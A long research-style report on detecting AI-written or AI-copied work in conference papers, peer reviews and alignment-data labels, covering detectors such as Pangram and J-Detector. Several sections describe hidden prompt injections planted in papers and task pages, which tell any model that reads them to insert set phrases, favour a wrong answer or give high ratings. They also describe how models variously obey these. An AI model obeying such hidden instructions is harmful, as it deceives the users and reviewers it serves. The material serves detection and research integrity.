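Older detectors score how predictable a text is. They use a language model to give each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Chatbots tend to choose likely tokens, so their text usually gets higher probabilities than human writing. The simplest detector averages the logarithms of these probabilities and flags any text whose average is above a threshold. Binoculars, a more refined detector, compares the text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is, under two related models. These methods can wrongly flag human writing that is predictable, as much formal prose is.

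Epoch AI, a research institute, describes Pangram as a neural network that learned to classify text from examples. The detector doesn't use perplexity. Pangram says it repeatedly looks for human texts that its network misclassifies and trains the network on them, which pushes the false-positive rate towards zero. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram flagged none of 495 human texts.

Training a detector works best on pairs of human and AI texts that differ in little except who wrote them. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) built such pairs using scientific papers from 2019–2021. They removed a passage, gave a language model the rest of the paper, and asked it to write the missing passage in the same style. Both versions cover the same subject at the same point in the paper, so a classifier can't succeed by learning which topics chatbots write about. They fine-tuned an open-weight model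 on more than 60,000 pairs, with AI passages from 15 different models. They then set the detection threshold using about 350,000 other human passages, so that only 0.1% of human text would exceed it.

### Windows, controls and decisions

NeurIPS (2026) described its procedure in a blog post, *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*. The track allowed authors to use AI "only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text" and required them to declare how they used it.

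Pangram splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability exceeds 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A score of 100% means that Pangram flagged every window, not that AI wrote every word. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%.

To check for false positives, the organisers ran Pangram on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a fairness and accountability conference whose papers resemble position papers. The papers predate ChatGPT, and none scored as high as 50%. A false-positive rate of about 2% could still produce no errors in 159 papers, and it would mean roughly 19 false accusations among 969 human-written submissions. Larger tests make such a high rate unlikely. For example, Visokay and colleagues ran the newer Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period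 before AI text was common, and it flagged two.

A few AI-written sentences may cause the detector to flag a 300-word window, so the organisers based their decisions on windows of about 100 words. This reduced the share of papers scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. But they published the FAccT 2022 control only for the longer windows, so it doesn't directly measure the false-positive rate of the procedure they used to decide authors' cases.

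| Score with 100-word windows | Additional condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected without appeal | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, or had another paper rejected | Rejected without appeal | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | Rejected without appeal | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors provide evidence | 123 |

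Considering an author's other submissions is reasonable, because someone who submits many AI-written papers is more likely to have submitted another. But one mistaken rejection can then lead to a second. The 50% rule is even harsher on innocent authors. An author who truthfully declares no AI use and scores 60% has the paper rejected, while an author who admits to using AI keeps a paper with the same score. The rule is defensible only if false positives are extremely rare.

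The organisers accepted many misses in return for fewer false accusations. With 100-word windows, about 605 papers (62.3%) scored at least 50%, and roughly 300 of those faced no sanction.

### Why short text defeats the detector

Before choosing the 100-word windows, the NeurIPS organisers tested how much detection they would lose. They ran Pangram with three window sizes on ten position papers that ChatGPT had written.

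| Window size | Average score | Papers scoring at least 50% | At least 70% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 100% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| About 100 words | 91% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| About 50 words | 61.8% | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Since ChatGPT wrote all the text, the average score is roughly Pangram's recall on a single window. If 30% of a dataset is AI-written, filtering with 91% recall would leave about 4% contamination, and 62% recall would leave about 14%. A paper has dozens of windows, so Pangram can miss some and still detect that the paper is AI-written, but a short critique may be only one window long.

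The trend suggests that recall for a 30-word reason would be below 60%, and perhaps far below. But Pangram would give no result for a text that short, because it requires at least 50 words. Pangram (2025) illustrates the reason for this minimum with the word "delve", which was nearly 15 times as common in AI writing as in human writing in its data, although a person could have written any single use of it. The reasons in NVIDIA's preference records are at most 50 words long, so nearly all of them would be too short. The comments in HelpSteer3 are 50 to 250 words, which is long enough to score, but the shorter ones are of lengths at which Pangram missed more than a third of the windows.

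Ten papers are too few to estimate any of these rates precisely. Catching ten out of ten is compatible with a true recall as low as 69%, and catching seven out of ten with anything from 35% to 93%. The hundreds of windows aren't independent tests, because windows from the same paper share a subject and style. ChatGPT wrote all ten papers, and nobody edited them. A 50-word window cut from an essay may also be easier or harder to classify than a complete 50-word reason that compares two answers. The test included no human papers, so it can't measure how often Pangram wrongly flags short human text.

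That last gap is important because a threshold that is safe on long text may not be safe on short text. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out the effect for detectors that average a score over tokens. Suppose that 1% of human texts of 200 tokens exceed the threshold, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. An average over fewer tokens varies more, so at 50 tokens the standard deviation doubles. The same threshold is then only 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and 12.2% of human texts exceed it. In general, if the threshold is z standard deviations above the human average at n₀ tokens, the false-positive rate at n tokens is

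1 − Φ( z √(n/n₀) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula assumes that the human average doesn't change with length. That was true of Binoculars, and a threshold meant to flag 5% of human passages at 200 tokens flagged 29% of those with 10 tokens. For the simple log-probability detector, the human average fell as passages got shorter. Its false-positive rate at 10 tokens was only 1%, but it also caught very little AI text.

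Janga and Zhan avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each length and giving no verdict at lengths where the detector catches too few AI passages. Binoculars, with its false-positive rate held at 5%, caught 59% of AI passages at 200 tokens, 22% at 50 and 16% at 30. A 30-word reason has about 40 tokens. The log-probability detector did worse at every length, and by their formula it would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%. The required length is inversely proportional to the square of the average difference between human and AI scores, so if newer models halve that difference, a detector needs four times as much text.

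These are older types of detector, and trained classifiers do better. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) summarises a study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, in which Pangram made almost no errors while open-source detection wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text. Pangram's accuracy largely held up even on passages of under 50 words, which is the best evidence for using detectors on short text, but the study predates the models of 2026. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), every detector tested, including a trained classifier, lost accuracy as the researchers cut essays from about 300 words to 50.

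Joining a worker's reasons together, as with watermarks, could get around the length problem, since ten 30-word reasons would fill one of Pangram's default windows. But in another NeurIPS test, Pangram never flagged a passage when AI had written 20% or less of it, so it might well miss a worker who copied one or two reasons in ten from an AI. Joined reasons also read differently from continuous prose, so Pangram's low false-positive rate on papers may not apply to them.

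### New models and technical writing

A detector's recall can fall when a new model comes out. Pangram (2026) released version 3.3 in May, after text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) quotes that version's error rates as 0.04% on human text and 0.14% on AI text.

Pangram missed far more AI-written text in scientific writing. Huang and colleagues tested version 3.3.2, the one NeurIPS used, on passages by five frontier models. It caught 58% of the prose and 13% of the mathematical proofs, while Pangram 4 caught 80% and 36%. The team's own detector, trained on scientific pairs, caught 96% of the prose and 94% of the proofs from the same kind of input, so the passages do contain a detectable signal. A company that buys many expert critiques might therefore do better with a detector trained on its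 own tasks, if it can afford to collect human examples.

If the 58% recall held for position papers, a paper written entirely by a frontier model would have about 58% of its windows flagged and would usually fall short of the 80% threshold. Recall was probably higher on position papers, because they contain little mathematics and because the models in the SnapJudge test could imitate the human-written paper around each passage. Still, the NeurIPS figures are more likely to understate than overstate the amount of AI writing.

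Frontier models can now detect AI-written text without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave them a document and asked them in a simple prompt who wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught about 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the twelve authors works at Pangram, but the paper's main result is that cheaper general models match its product. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, against $376 for Pangram. The documents averaged 751 words, so the test doesn't contradict the poor results on short text.

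Desai and colleagues also asked the models who had come up with a text's ideas, as distinct from its wording. This matters for alignment data because a worker may put a chatbot's judgment in their own words. For stories that people had written from a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of cases, while Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. Ideas may be harder to attribute in alignment data, because a story involves many choices of character and plot, while a reason such as "Answer 2 gets the date wrong" contains one idea, which any careful person or chatbot might have.

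OpenAI's instructions to its reviewers forbid detectors as unreliable, which looks too sweeping for text of several hundred words. Human readers may well be less reliable than detectors. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, admissions staff rated how likely each essay was to be AI-written. If GPTZero's labels are treated as correct, staff would have rated an AI essay as more likely to be AI-written than a human one about 70% of the time.

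### Polished text and version histories

Conference authors and data workers may both use AI for light editing, so a useful detector must not flag such text. NeurIPS took ten 100-word passages from FAccT 2022 papers and had GPT-5.5 change or replace them. Pangram flagged none of the uses that the organisers considered permissible, which included proofreading, light copy-editing and apparently also borderline cases such as heavy rewording and translation. It did flag passages that AI had written from a one-sentence plan and AI passages that a person had lightly edited.

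Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, got a very different result. They had Gemini 3 Flash polish published abstracts and ran Pangram 3.2 on both versions. Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013–2015 but 64% of their polished versions. For abstracts from 2023–2025, it flagged 80% of the polished versions, although some of those originals may already have contained AI text.

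The difference probably comes from the instructions. Karr and colleagues asked for a rewrite that improved the prose and sounded more human, while NeurIPS tested narrower requests separately. Karr and colleagues also used a lower threshold, 0.5, but raising it to 0.6 changed almost nothing. So whether Pangram flags edited text seems to depend on how much of the wording the chatbot replaces. A worker who asks a chatbot to "improve this" could easily get back enough new wording to trigger a flag.

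NeurIPS let the 123 authors in the middle group answer with a version history. By June 15, they had to link to an online copy of the paper and mark three versions: the last one before AI was used, the one just after the heaviest AI editing, and the final submission. They also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the result.

This is better evidence than a detector score because it bears on who developed the argument rather than who chose the words. It also takes more work, and some honest authors may struggle to provide it. People who wrote offline may have no version history, and those who used no AI have no AI editing to mark, though the organisers said they might accept equivalent evidence. The 178 papers in the other groups had no ordinary right of appeal, so authors with the highest scores could not use a version history to show that Pangram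 was wrong.

A labelling company's task page could automatically save drafts of a long critique, so workers wouldn't have to keep their own. For a 30-word reason, a version history adds little to a typing log, since most people write two sentences in one go. Neither record shows whether the worker consulted a chatbot beforehand.

### Raters who write in a second language

Many raters write in a second language, and the best-known finding about detectors is that they are unfair to such writers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reprints the 2023 study. Seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The likely cause was the TOEFL writers' limited vocabulary, which makes text more predictable.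 When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the word choice in the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

That result describes the detectors of 2023. The best commercial ones no longer seem to have the problem, at least with longer texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, with essays of 250 to 500 words, and found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. Pangram reports wrongly flagging 0.032% of second-language English texts, compared with 0.01% of texts in general. Even if that difference is real, it amounts to about two extra false flags in 10,000 texts. But applicants to a competitive programme probably write better English than many data workers, so a company should test its own raters' writing.

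Some freely available detectors remain unusable for this purpose. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 of them on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing firm where one of the three researchers works. On manuscripts from 2018–2022, which they treat as human-written, false-positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple predictability score. RoBERTa, a trained classifier, flagged 93%, so training alone does not ensure that a detector is fair.

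Professional editing by native speakers lowered the false-positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study has no comparison group of native speakers, so its results don't reveal how much of the error comes from writing in a second language and how much from academic style. Whatever the cause, a labelling company that picked a free detector and kept its default threshold could accuse nearly all of its honest workers of using AI.

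A good detector is probably more likely to flag second-language raters for the help they use than for their own English. They have more reason than native speakers to ask a chatbot for a translation or a smoother sentence, and Karr and colleagues' results suggest that this can trigger a flag. Projects in languages other than English also face lower recall. Pangram 4 caught 71% of the non-English AI texts in Visokay and colleagues' test.

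### Peer reviews as a comparison

Peer reviews are the conference documents most like alignment data. A reviewer reads someone else's work, explains its faults and gives it a score, much as a rater does with a chatbot's answer. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) analysed all the reviews for ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference. Pangram classified 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and detected some AI involvement in more than half. ICLR allowed reviewers to use a language model for spelling and grammar, but treated a review written entirely by one as a possible breach of its code of ethics.

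Emi works for Pangram, which benefits commercially from a high figure. But the company published its results for every review, and the reviews are public, so others can check the results. As a control, Emi ran the same detector on reviews from 2022, and it flagged none of them as fully AI-generated, so false positives are unlikely to make up most of the 21%.

Reviews with more AI text also had higher average scores. Emi argues that reviewers were letting the chatbot decide the scores, because the averages should have been the same if they had used it only to phrase their own opinions. That is plausible, but reviewers who are in a hurry or know less about the subject may also be both more lenient and more likely to use a chatbot. Comparing AI and human reviews of the same papers would rule out differences between papers as the cause, but not differences between reviewers. If ratings of chatbot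 answers follow the same pattern, a developer would get scores that are too generous under either explanation.

ICLR's organisers used detectors more cautiously than NeurIPS did. They used them only to select papers and reviews for closer reading, and took action only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence of a violation, such as a false claim or an invented reference. This protects people from a detector's mistakes, but it lets through any AI-written review that contains no obvious errors. That is acceptable for a conference that mainly wants accurate reviews, but not for a developer paying for independent human judgment, who needs to exclude a chatbot's critique even when it is fluent and error-free. ICML, a third large AI conference, avoided judging style in 2026 by hiding instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers.

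## Hidden instructions in papers sent to ICML 2026 reviewers

In 2026, ICML caught 506 reviewers who had used a language model after agreeing not to. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper telling any model that read it to include two particular phrases in its review, then searched the reviews for those phrases. Even in a very short text, finding the phrases is much stronger evidence of model use than a detector's score. But the method probably missed most of the reviewers who used a model, and a buyer of alignment data would have the same difficulty catching people who used one.

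### Two phrases from a list of 170,000

ICML received 24,661 papers and had two policies for reviewers. One banned language models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge the work. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to review under the ban.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe how they enforced the ban in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and added to the PDF an instruction, invisible to human readers, to use both phrases in the review.

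The dictionary's 170,000 phrases form about 14.4 billion pairs (170,000 × 169,999 / 2), so the chance of drawing any particular pair is less than one in ten billion. A false match is somewhat more likely, because a person may happen to use several phrases from the dictionary. A review with eight of them contains 28 pairs, and the chance that one of these is the chosen pair is about 1 in 500 million. If each of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained eight phrases, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 10,000. Agarwal and colleagues published the same figure, so the real reviews probably contained about eight phrases each. With one hidden phrase per paper instead of two, the same reviews would have produced two or three false matches.

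### Controlling errors across thousands of reviews

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). It makes no assumptions about how people write, because the organisers draw the phrases at random and a reviewer who never sees the instruction can't be influenced by the draw. A reviewer with an unusual style won't trigger the check repeatedly, because each paper gets a new draw.

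Testing thousands of reviews still creates many chances for error. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests, which makes it too strict here. One of the lists that Rao and colleagues tried contained 109,989 invented citations, each a surname and a year, so a human review containing one listed citation has a 1 in 109,989 chance of containing the one drawn. To keep the chance of any false flag among 10,022 reviews below 5%, Bonferroni requires that chance to be no more than 1 in 200,440 for each review. No match can meet that limit, so the test would never flag anything.

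Rao and colleagues instead count how many listed phrases the reviews contain before checking which ones the organisers drew. If review i contains mᵢ of the N phrases on the list, then

chance of at least one false flag ≤ (m₁ + m₂ + … ) / N.

The 10,022 reviews in the example came from ICLR 2021, before ChatGPT, and contained about 320 of the listed citations in total. The limit is therefore 320/109,989, or 0.3%, so the organisers could safely flag every match. When the total is too high, the procedure sets aside the most common phrases and the reviews with the most phrases until the total is low enough.

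The citation method caught all 100 AI-written reviews that the researchers had added and flagged none of the human ones, with the chance of any false flag limited to 1%. It also falsely flagged none of 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. A list of 1,000 rare technical terms was useless under the same limit, because nearly every human review contained at least one of them.

### Rejected papers

In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed ICML's hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. The check flagged 795 reviews, about 1.5% of those under the ban. People inspected each one to make sure the reviewer had not simply mentioned the hidden text. The organisers deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews.

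Authors who submit a paper to ICML must nominate a qualified person to review other submissions. The organisers rejected the paper if that person had broken the ban. They rejected 497 papers, linked to 398 of the 506 reviewers.

Such a penalty also falls on co-authors who did nothing wrong, so the organisers had good reason to put avoiding false positives ahead of high recall. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 500 reviews. The hidden phrases are also more direct evidence of a breach than a detector's result, because they show that someone gave the paper to a model. A developer cleaning a dataset, by contrast, mainly needs high recall.

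### Why 795 is a lower bound

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed ICML reviewers anonymously in July for *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Of 732 who said they had reviewed under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a language model. The survey excluded the 506 reviewers whom the organisers had already caught, who make up less than 5% of all those under the ban. These figures suggest that the check caught fewer than one in five of the reviewers who used a model.

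That estimate is rough because the respondents were volunteers and included a disproportionate number of the best-rated reviewers. However, Kim and colleagues also ran Pangram on a sample of reviews. It classified only about half of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, and the rest as AI-generated or mixed.

Models that didn't follow the instruction explain little of the gap. If 80% followed it, correcting for the others raises the share of affected reviews only from 1.5% to 1.9%. How reviewers used models probably matters much more. Among those who used one, 74% said they used it to edit or polish their own text. This was the most common use, and it doesn't require uploading the paper. Reviewers could also delete the phrases, and the method was public for almost the entire review period. Several survey respondents praised the check but called it "already obsolete".

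The same test flagged about 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy. A match there did not prove a violation, because those reviewers were allowed to upload the paper and ask a model to polish their review.

Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned some willing reviewers to the two policies, which gives better evidence on whether AI use affects scores than Pangram's earlier comparison of ICLR reviews. Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. Scores for the same paper differed by only 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.071. But the policies changed AI use in only about 13% of reviews, so AI use could still raise or lower an affected score by about half a point.

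### Objections to hidden prompts

NeurIPS also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026, after Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair and a co-inventor of the method, shared it. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports the objections that followed. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship between organisers and reviewers.

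Auer also reported that converting a PDF to a Word document made the hidden text visible. Auer initially rejected the paper, believing that its authors had planted the instruction. The suspicion was reasonable, because some authors do try to manipulate AI reviewers. When Rao and colleagues hid a request for a rating of 9 or 10 in a sample of papers, a model's average rating rose from 7.0 to 8.2. ICML forbids authors from planting prompts, but does not penalise prompts that only try to detect AI reviewing.

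Auer withdrew the rejection after finding hidden text in a second paper. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that when reviewers report the prompts, it asks them not to penalise the papers. This doesn't help an author whose reviewer notices a prompt but doesn't report it.

Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. She called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved and puts too much blank on reviewers. Repeating the prompt may also be a statistical problem. A person could easily write "The claims of the paper", one of the phrases NeurIPS used. If every paper had the same phrases, someone who habitually used them could trigger the check repeatedly. Random draws are meant to prevent this.

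Shah replied that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible", pointed to the hundreds of reviewers caught this way, and reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of pasted AI reviews. This addresses whether the method works, but not Auer's complaint about trust. The survey is a better answer to Auer, because more than a fifth of respondents under the ban admitted breaking a rule they had accepted, so trust alone was not enough. Organisers could prevent mistaken rejections by telling all reviewers that the papers contain hidden text, although this would also warn the dishonest ones.

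### Using the method on written critiques

A buyer of alignment data could hide similar instructions in the items that workers critique, choosing new phrases at random for every worker and item. A 30-word critique is even less likely than a long review to contain the right phrases by chance, but a worker would also notice two odd phrases in it more easily.

Hidden text also works only if the worker gives it to the model. Uploading a PDF does this automatically, but a worker who copies only the two answers or photographs the screen may leave it out. If a buyer caught one in five AI-made items, filtering would lower their share of a dataset only from 30% to about 26%.

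Models also differ in whether they follow hidden instructions. In *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) hid instructions in student assignments using invisible characters. Several Claude, Gemini and Grok models followed them in all 12 trials, while the latest GPT-5 models never did, probably because OpenAI removes such characters. In a later test, Claude Opus 5 ignored the instruction and warned the user about it.

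Developers have good reason to make models resist hidden instructions, because attackers also use them to hijack AI systems. But a developer that succeeds makes hidden instructions less effective at catching contractors who use its chatbot.

Aiersilan and colleagues recommend telling students in advance that checks may take place, and treating a match as a reason to talk with the student. The same advice suits data work, because under a policy like Mercor's, a worker might paste the whole task into a chatbot just to correct the grammar. The phrases could then appear in a critique even if the judgment was entirely the worker's own.

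### Planted items for choices

A preference label can't contain a phrase. The hidden instruction could instead tell a model which answer to prefer, but on an ordinary comparison an honest worker might prefer that answer too. If a model followed the instruction, it would also corrupt the label.

A buyer could instead plant comparisons in which one answer is clearly wrong, and have the hidden instruction ask for that answer. A careful person would choose the right answer, while a worker who copied the choice of a model that followed the instruction would choose the wrong one. Without the instruction, these comparisons would catch only careless people. According to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), Westwood's AI agent passed about 99.8% of standard attention checks.

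Suppose a worker completes ten independent planted items with two options each. Someone who answers by coin flip has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing all ten instructed answers, but a model that follows each instruction 80% of the time would choose all ten only about 11% of the time. Requiring eight matches out of ten would raise recall to 68%, but would also flag 5.5% of coin-flippers. That may be acceptable for removing bad data, since random answers are worthless too, but it is not good enough for accusing someone of using AI. A careful worker who gets one item in ten wrong would have less than a one in a million chance of reaching eight matches.

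The 80% figure is probably too optimistic for this use, because it comes from requests to include harmless phrases, and a model may be less willing to endorse an obviously wrong answer. Planted items also take up paid time, and workers who recognise them can answer those themselves and use a chatbot for the rest.

A hidden tick-box can detect AI agents without relying on a wrong answer. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which nine AI agents each completed a survey 40 times. Hidden text in one part of the page caught five of the agents every time, but never caught the four closed commercial ones. An invisible tick-box caught 59% of all runs, but only 3% of those by OpenAI's agent. A tick-box could work on tasks that involve no writing, but it would catch only software that operates the page, not a worker who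 consults a chatbot separately.

### Trust and leftover text

Hidden instructions could also mislead honest workers. A screen reader might read one aloud to a blind contractor, who could reasonably take it for part of the task and choose the wrong answer. Contractors have more to lose than reviewers if a company treats that as cheating. A buyer would need to test the page with assistive tools and let workers explain an answer that matches the hidden instruction before it dismisses anyone.

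The planted text can also end up in the training data. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that prompts meant for AI reviewers have appeared in published papers. If a buyer exports task pages without removing the hidden instructions, a model trained on them could learn to obey commands that its users can't see.

Planted phrases can also distort the critiques. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, a hidden instruction told ChatGPT to mention "weak supervised learning" as if the paper discussed it. ChatGPT then criticised the paper for not exploring the idea in enough depth. A critique model trained on that review would learn to invent faults. Deleting only the phrase would leave the false criticism, so the buyer should discard the whole critique. The buyer should also store the hidden instructions separately from the task text and exclude every planted comparison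 from reward-model training.

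## Detecting AI use in preference labels that contain no text

Watermark checks and AI-text detectors can't assess a preference label such as −2, because it contains no text. Two research teams have shown that developers can still detect copied choices by examining many of them together. *Who's Your Judge?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares a rater's choices with those language models typically make. Zhang and colleagues measure whether a rater's choices contain anything that a chatbot could not have supplied. Both methods can catch raters who copy everything from a chatbot, if the developer correctly guesses which chatbot they used, but are much less effective against raters who copy selectively.

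### How J-Detector recognises a model's taste

Language models that compare answers tend to favour long, polished and confident ones, somewhat more than people do. Choosing the longer answer once proves nothing, but doing so again and again where people are divided starts to look like a model's habit. Li and colleagues built a program called J-Detector to find such habits. It uses three kinds of information about each record:

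- the scores or choice that the rater entered
- measurements of the answers, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability, sentence complexity and the frequency of hedging words such as "possibly"
- ratings of the answers' style, wording, format and quality by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model

When a label compares two answers, J-Detector uses the differences between them, such as how much longer the first one is. Qwen's ratings help because language models share many biases, so one model's ratings roughly indicate what another would have chosen.

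The classifier is a standard one, such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It learns from records whose source is known, and gives each new record a score that is higher the more likely it is that a model made the judgment. J-Detector assesses several records from one rater by adding their scores, so weak evidence can accumulate quickly. If 16 records are independent and each favours a model at odds of 3 to 2, the combined odds are more than 600 to 1.

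To train and test the program, Li and colleagues had 20 language models judge the items in four datasets that already had human judgments. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, each answer gets five ratings from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In HelpSteer3, also from NVIDIA, each pair of answers gets a single preference score from −3 to 3. The third dataset consists of peer reviews from NeurIPS, and the fourth, ANTIQUE, consists of passages ranked by how well they answer a question.

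### Five ratings compared with one choice

The table shows results for groups of four judgments. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. The last column is for RoBERTa, a small language model given only the scores.

| Dataset | Each judgment contains | F1, J-Detector | F1, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Five ratings | 99.5–99.8% | 98.1% |
| NeurIPS reviews | Five scores | 97.0–98.7% | 96.2% |
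| ANTIQUE | A ranking | 82.6–85.4% | 30.0% |
| HelpSteer3 | One choice | 68.1–74.0% | 50.9% |

AI labels are easy to detect in HelpSteer2 because its five ratings form a pattern. The ratings can combine in 3,125 ways, and people and models use those combinations so differently that RoBERTa rarely needed the text of the answers to distinguish human labels from AI ones. When Li and colleagues kept only one of the five scores in each NeurIPS review, F1 fell from 97.2% to 72.3%, about the same as for HelpSteer3's single choices.

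The near-perfect result probably overstates how well J-Detector would do against real workers. Li and colleagues' prompt listed the five qualities and the range from 0 to 4 but did not define the levels, so the models had no definition of a complexity of 2, for example. A worker who pasted a project's full guidelines into a chatbot would probably get ratings closer to human ratings.

The F1 of about 70% on HelpSteer3 makes J-Detector look better than it is, because a program that flags everything would score 67% on a test where half the groups are AI-made. A better measure is the chance that J-Detector gives a random AI-made group a higher total than a random human one, which was 73% to 77%. If the totals for both kinds of group follow bell curves of equal width, even the best of these versions would catch only about 10% of AI-made groups when its threshold is set to flag 1% of human groups.

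### How many choices a developer needs

J-Detector performs much better when it pools more choices. On HelpSteer3, its F1 rose from 63.9% with a single choice to 85.0% with 16. It performs worse with coarser scales. When Li and colleagues merged the three strengths of preference on each side into one, F1 fell from 72.9% to 57.7%, so J-Detector has much less information to use if a project records only "first" or "second".

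Li and colleagues summarise these effects in a formula:

detectability = 1 − exp(−β · m · d · log S · Δ²)

Here m is the number of judgments in the group, d the number of scores in each judgment and S the number of levels on the scale. Δ measures how far the model's distribution of judgments is from people's, and β is a constant that depends on the dataset and the model. Because Δ is squared, halving it quadruples the number of labels needed for the same detectability.

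By this formula, four HelpSteer2 judgments should be worth about 16 or 17 HelpSteer3 choices. But J-Detector reached only 85.0% with 16 HelpSteer3 choices, and more than 99% with four HelpSteer2 judgments. The most likely reason is that models differ from people more in how they assign a set of five ratings than in which answer they prefer.

The bell-curve assumption makes it possible to estimate what larger groups would allow. It predicts an F1 of about 85% for 16 choices, which matches the measured value. With a 1% false-positive rate, it implies the following recall:

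| Choices by one worker | Copied all of them | Copied a random half |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 4% |
| 16 | 41% | 10% |
| 64 | 97% | 41% |

A contractor who does 30 comparisons a day would complete 64 in a little over two days. At that rate, J-Detector could soon catch a contractor who copies every label from a chatbot, if it had been trained on labels from the same chatbot.

The estimate treats every choice as independent evidence, so it understates the risk of false accusations when choices are judged in large groups. Honest raters have lasting habits too. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators. Among the ten who judged both the helpfulness and the harmlessness of answers, those who often chose "neutral" on one task also tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.73. A rater who likes long, polished answers will probably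 go on liking them, so each extra batch would strengthen a false accusation of AI use.

### Mixed models and models closer to people

J-Detector does much worse when the AI-made labels come from several models. When Li and colleagues mixed judgments from up to ten models in both the training and the test data, F1 on HelpSteer2 fell from 99.8% to 66.9%. A detector that flagged every label as AI-made would score about the same on a balanced test. The high scores therefore apply when the developer knows which model the workers use. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes J-Detector as able to "reliably distinguish" AI judgments across datasets. That description is fair for five-part ratings by one known model, but too generous for single choices or an unknown mixture of models.

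Li and colleagues found a clear negative correlation between a model's detectability and its score on LMArena, a website where the public votes on chatbots' answers. Commercial models were generally harder to detect than open-weight ones, and larger models harder than smaller ones in the same family. Reasoning models and models trained specially as judges were harder still.

This is to be expected, because developers train models to produce and recognise answers that people prefer. The better that training works, the harder it is to tell a model's choices from human ones. All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the HelpSteer3 results probably overstate how easy it is to detect choices made by the chatbots that contractors use now.

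### Whether AI labels can pass as human

Other researchers have studied the same resemblance to decide when a model can openly replace a paid annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed leaving out each annotator in turn and testing whether a model agrees with the remaining ones about as well as the omitted person does. They found that models could sometimes replace people, and that closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones.

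He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, went further and tested whether a model can blend in, which they call a Statistical Turing Test. They measured a group's agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance),

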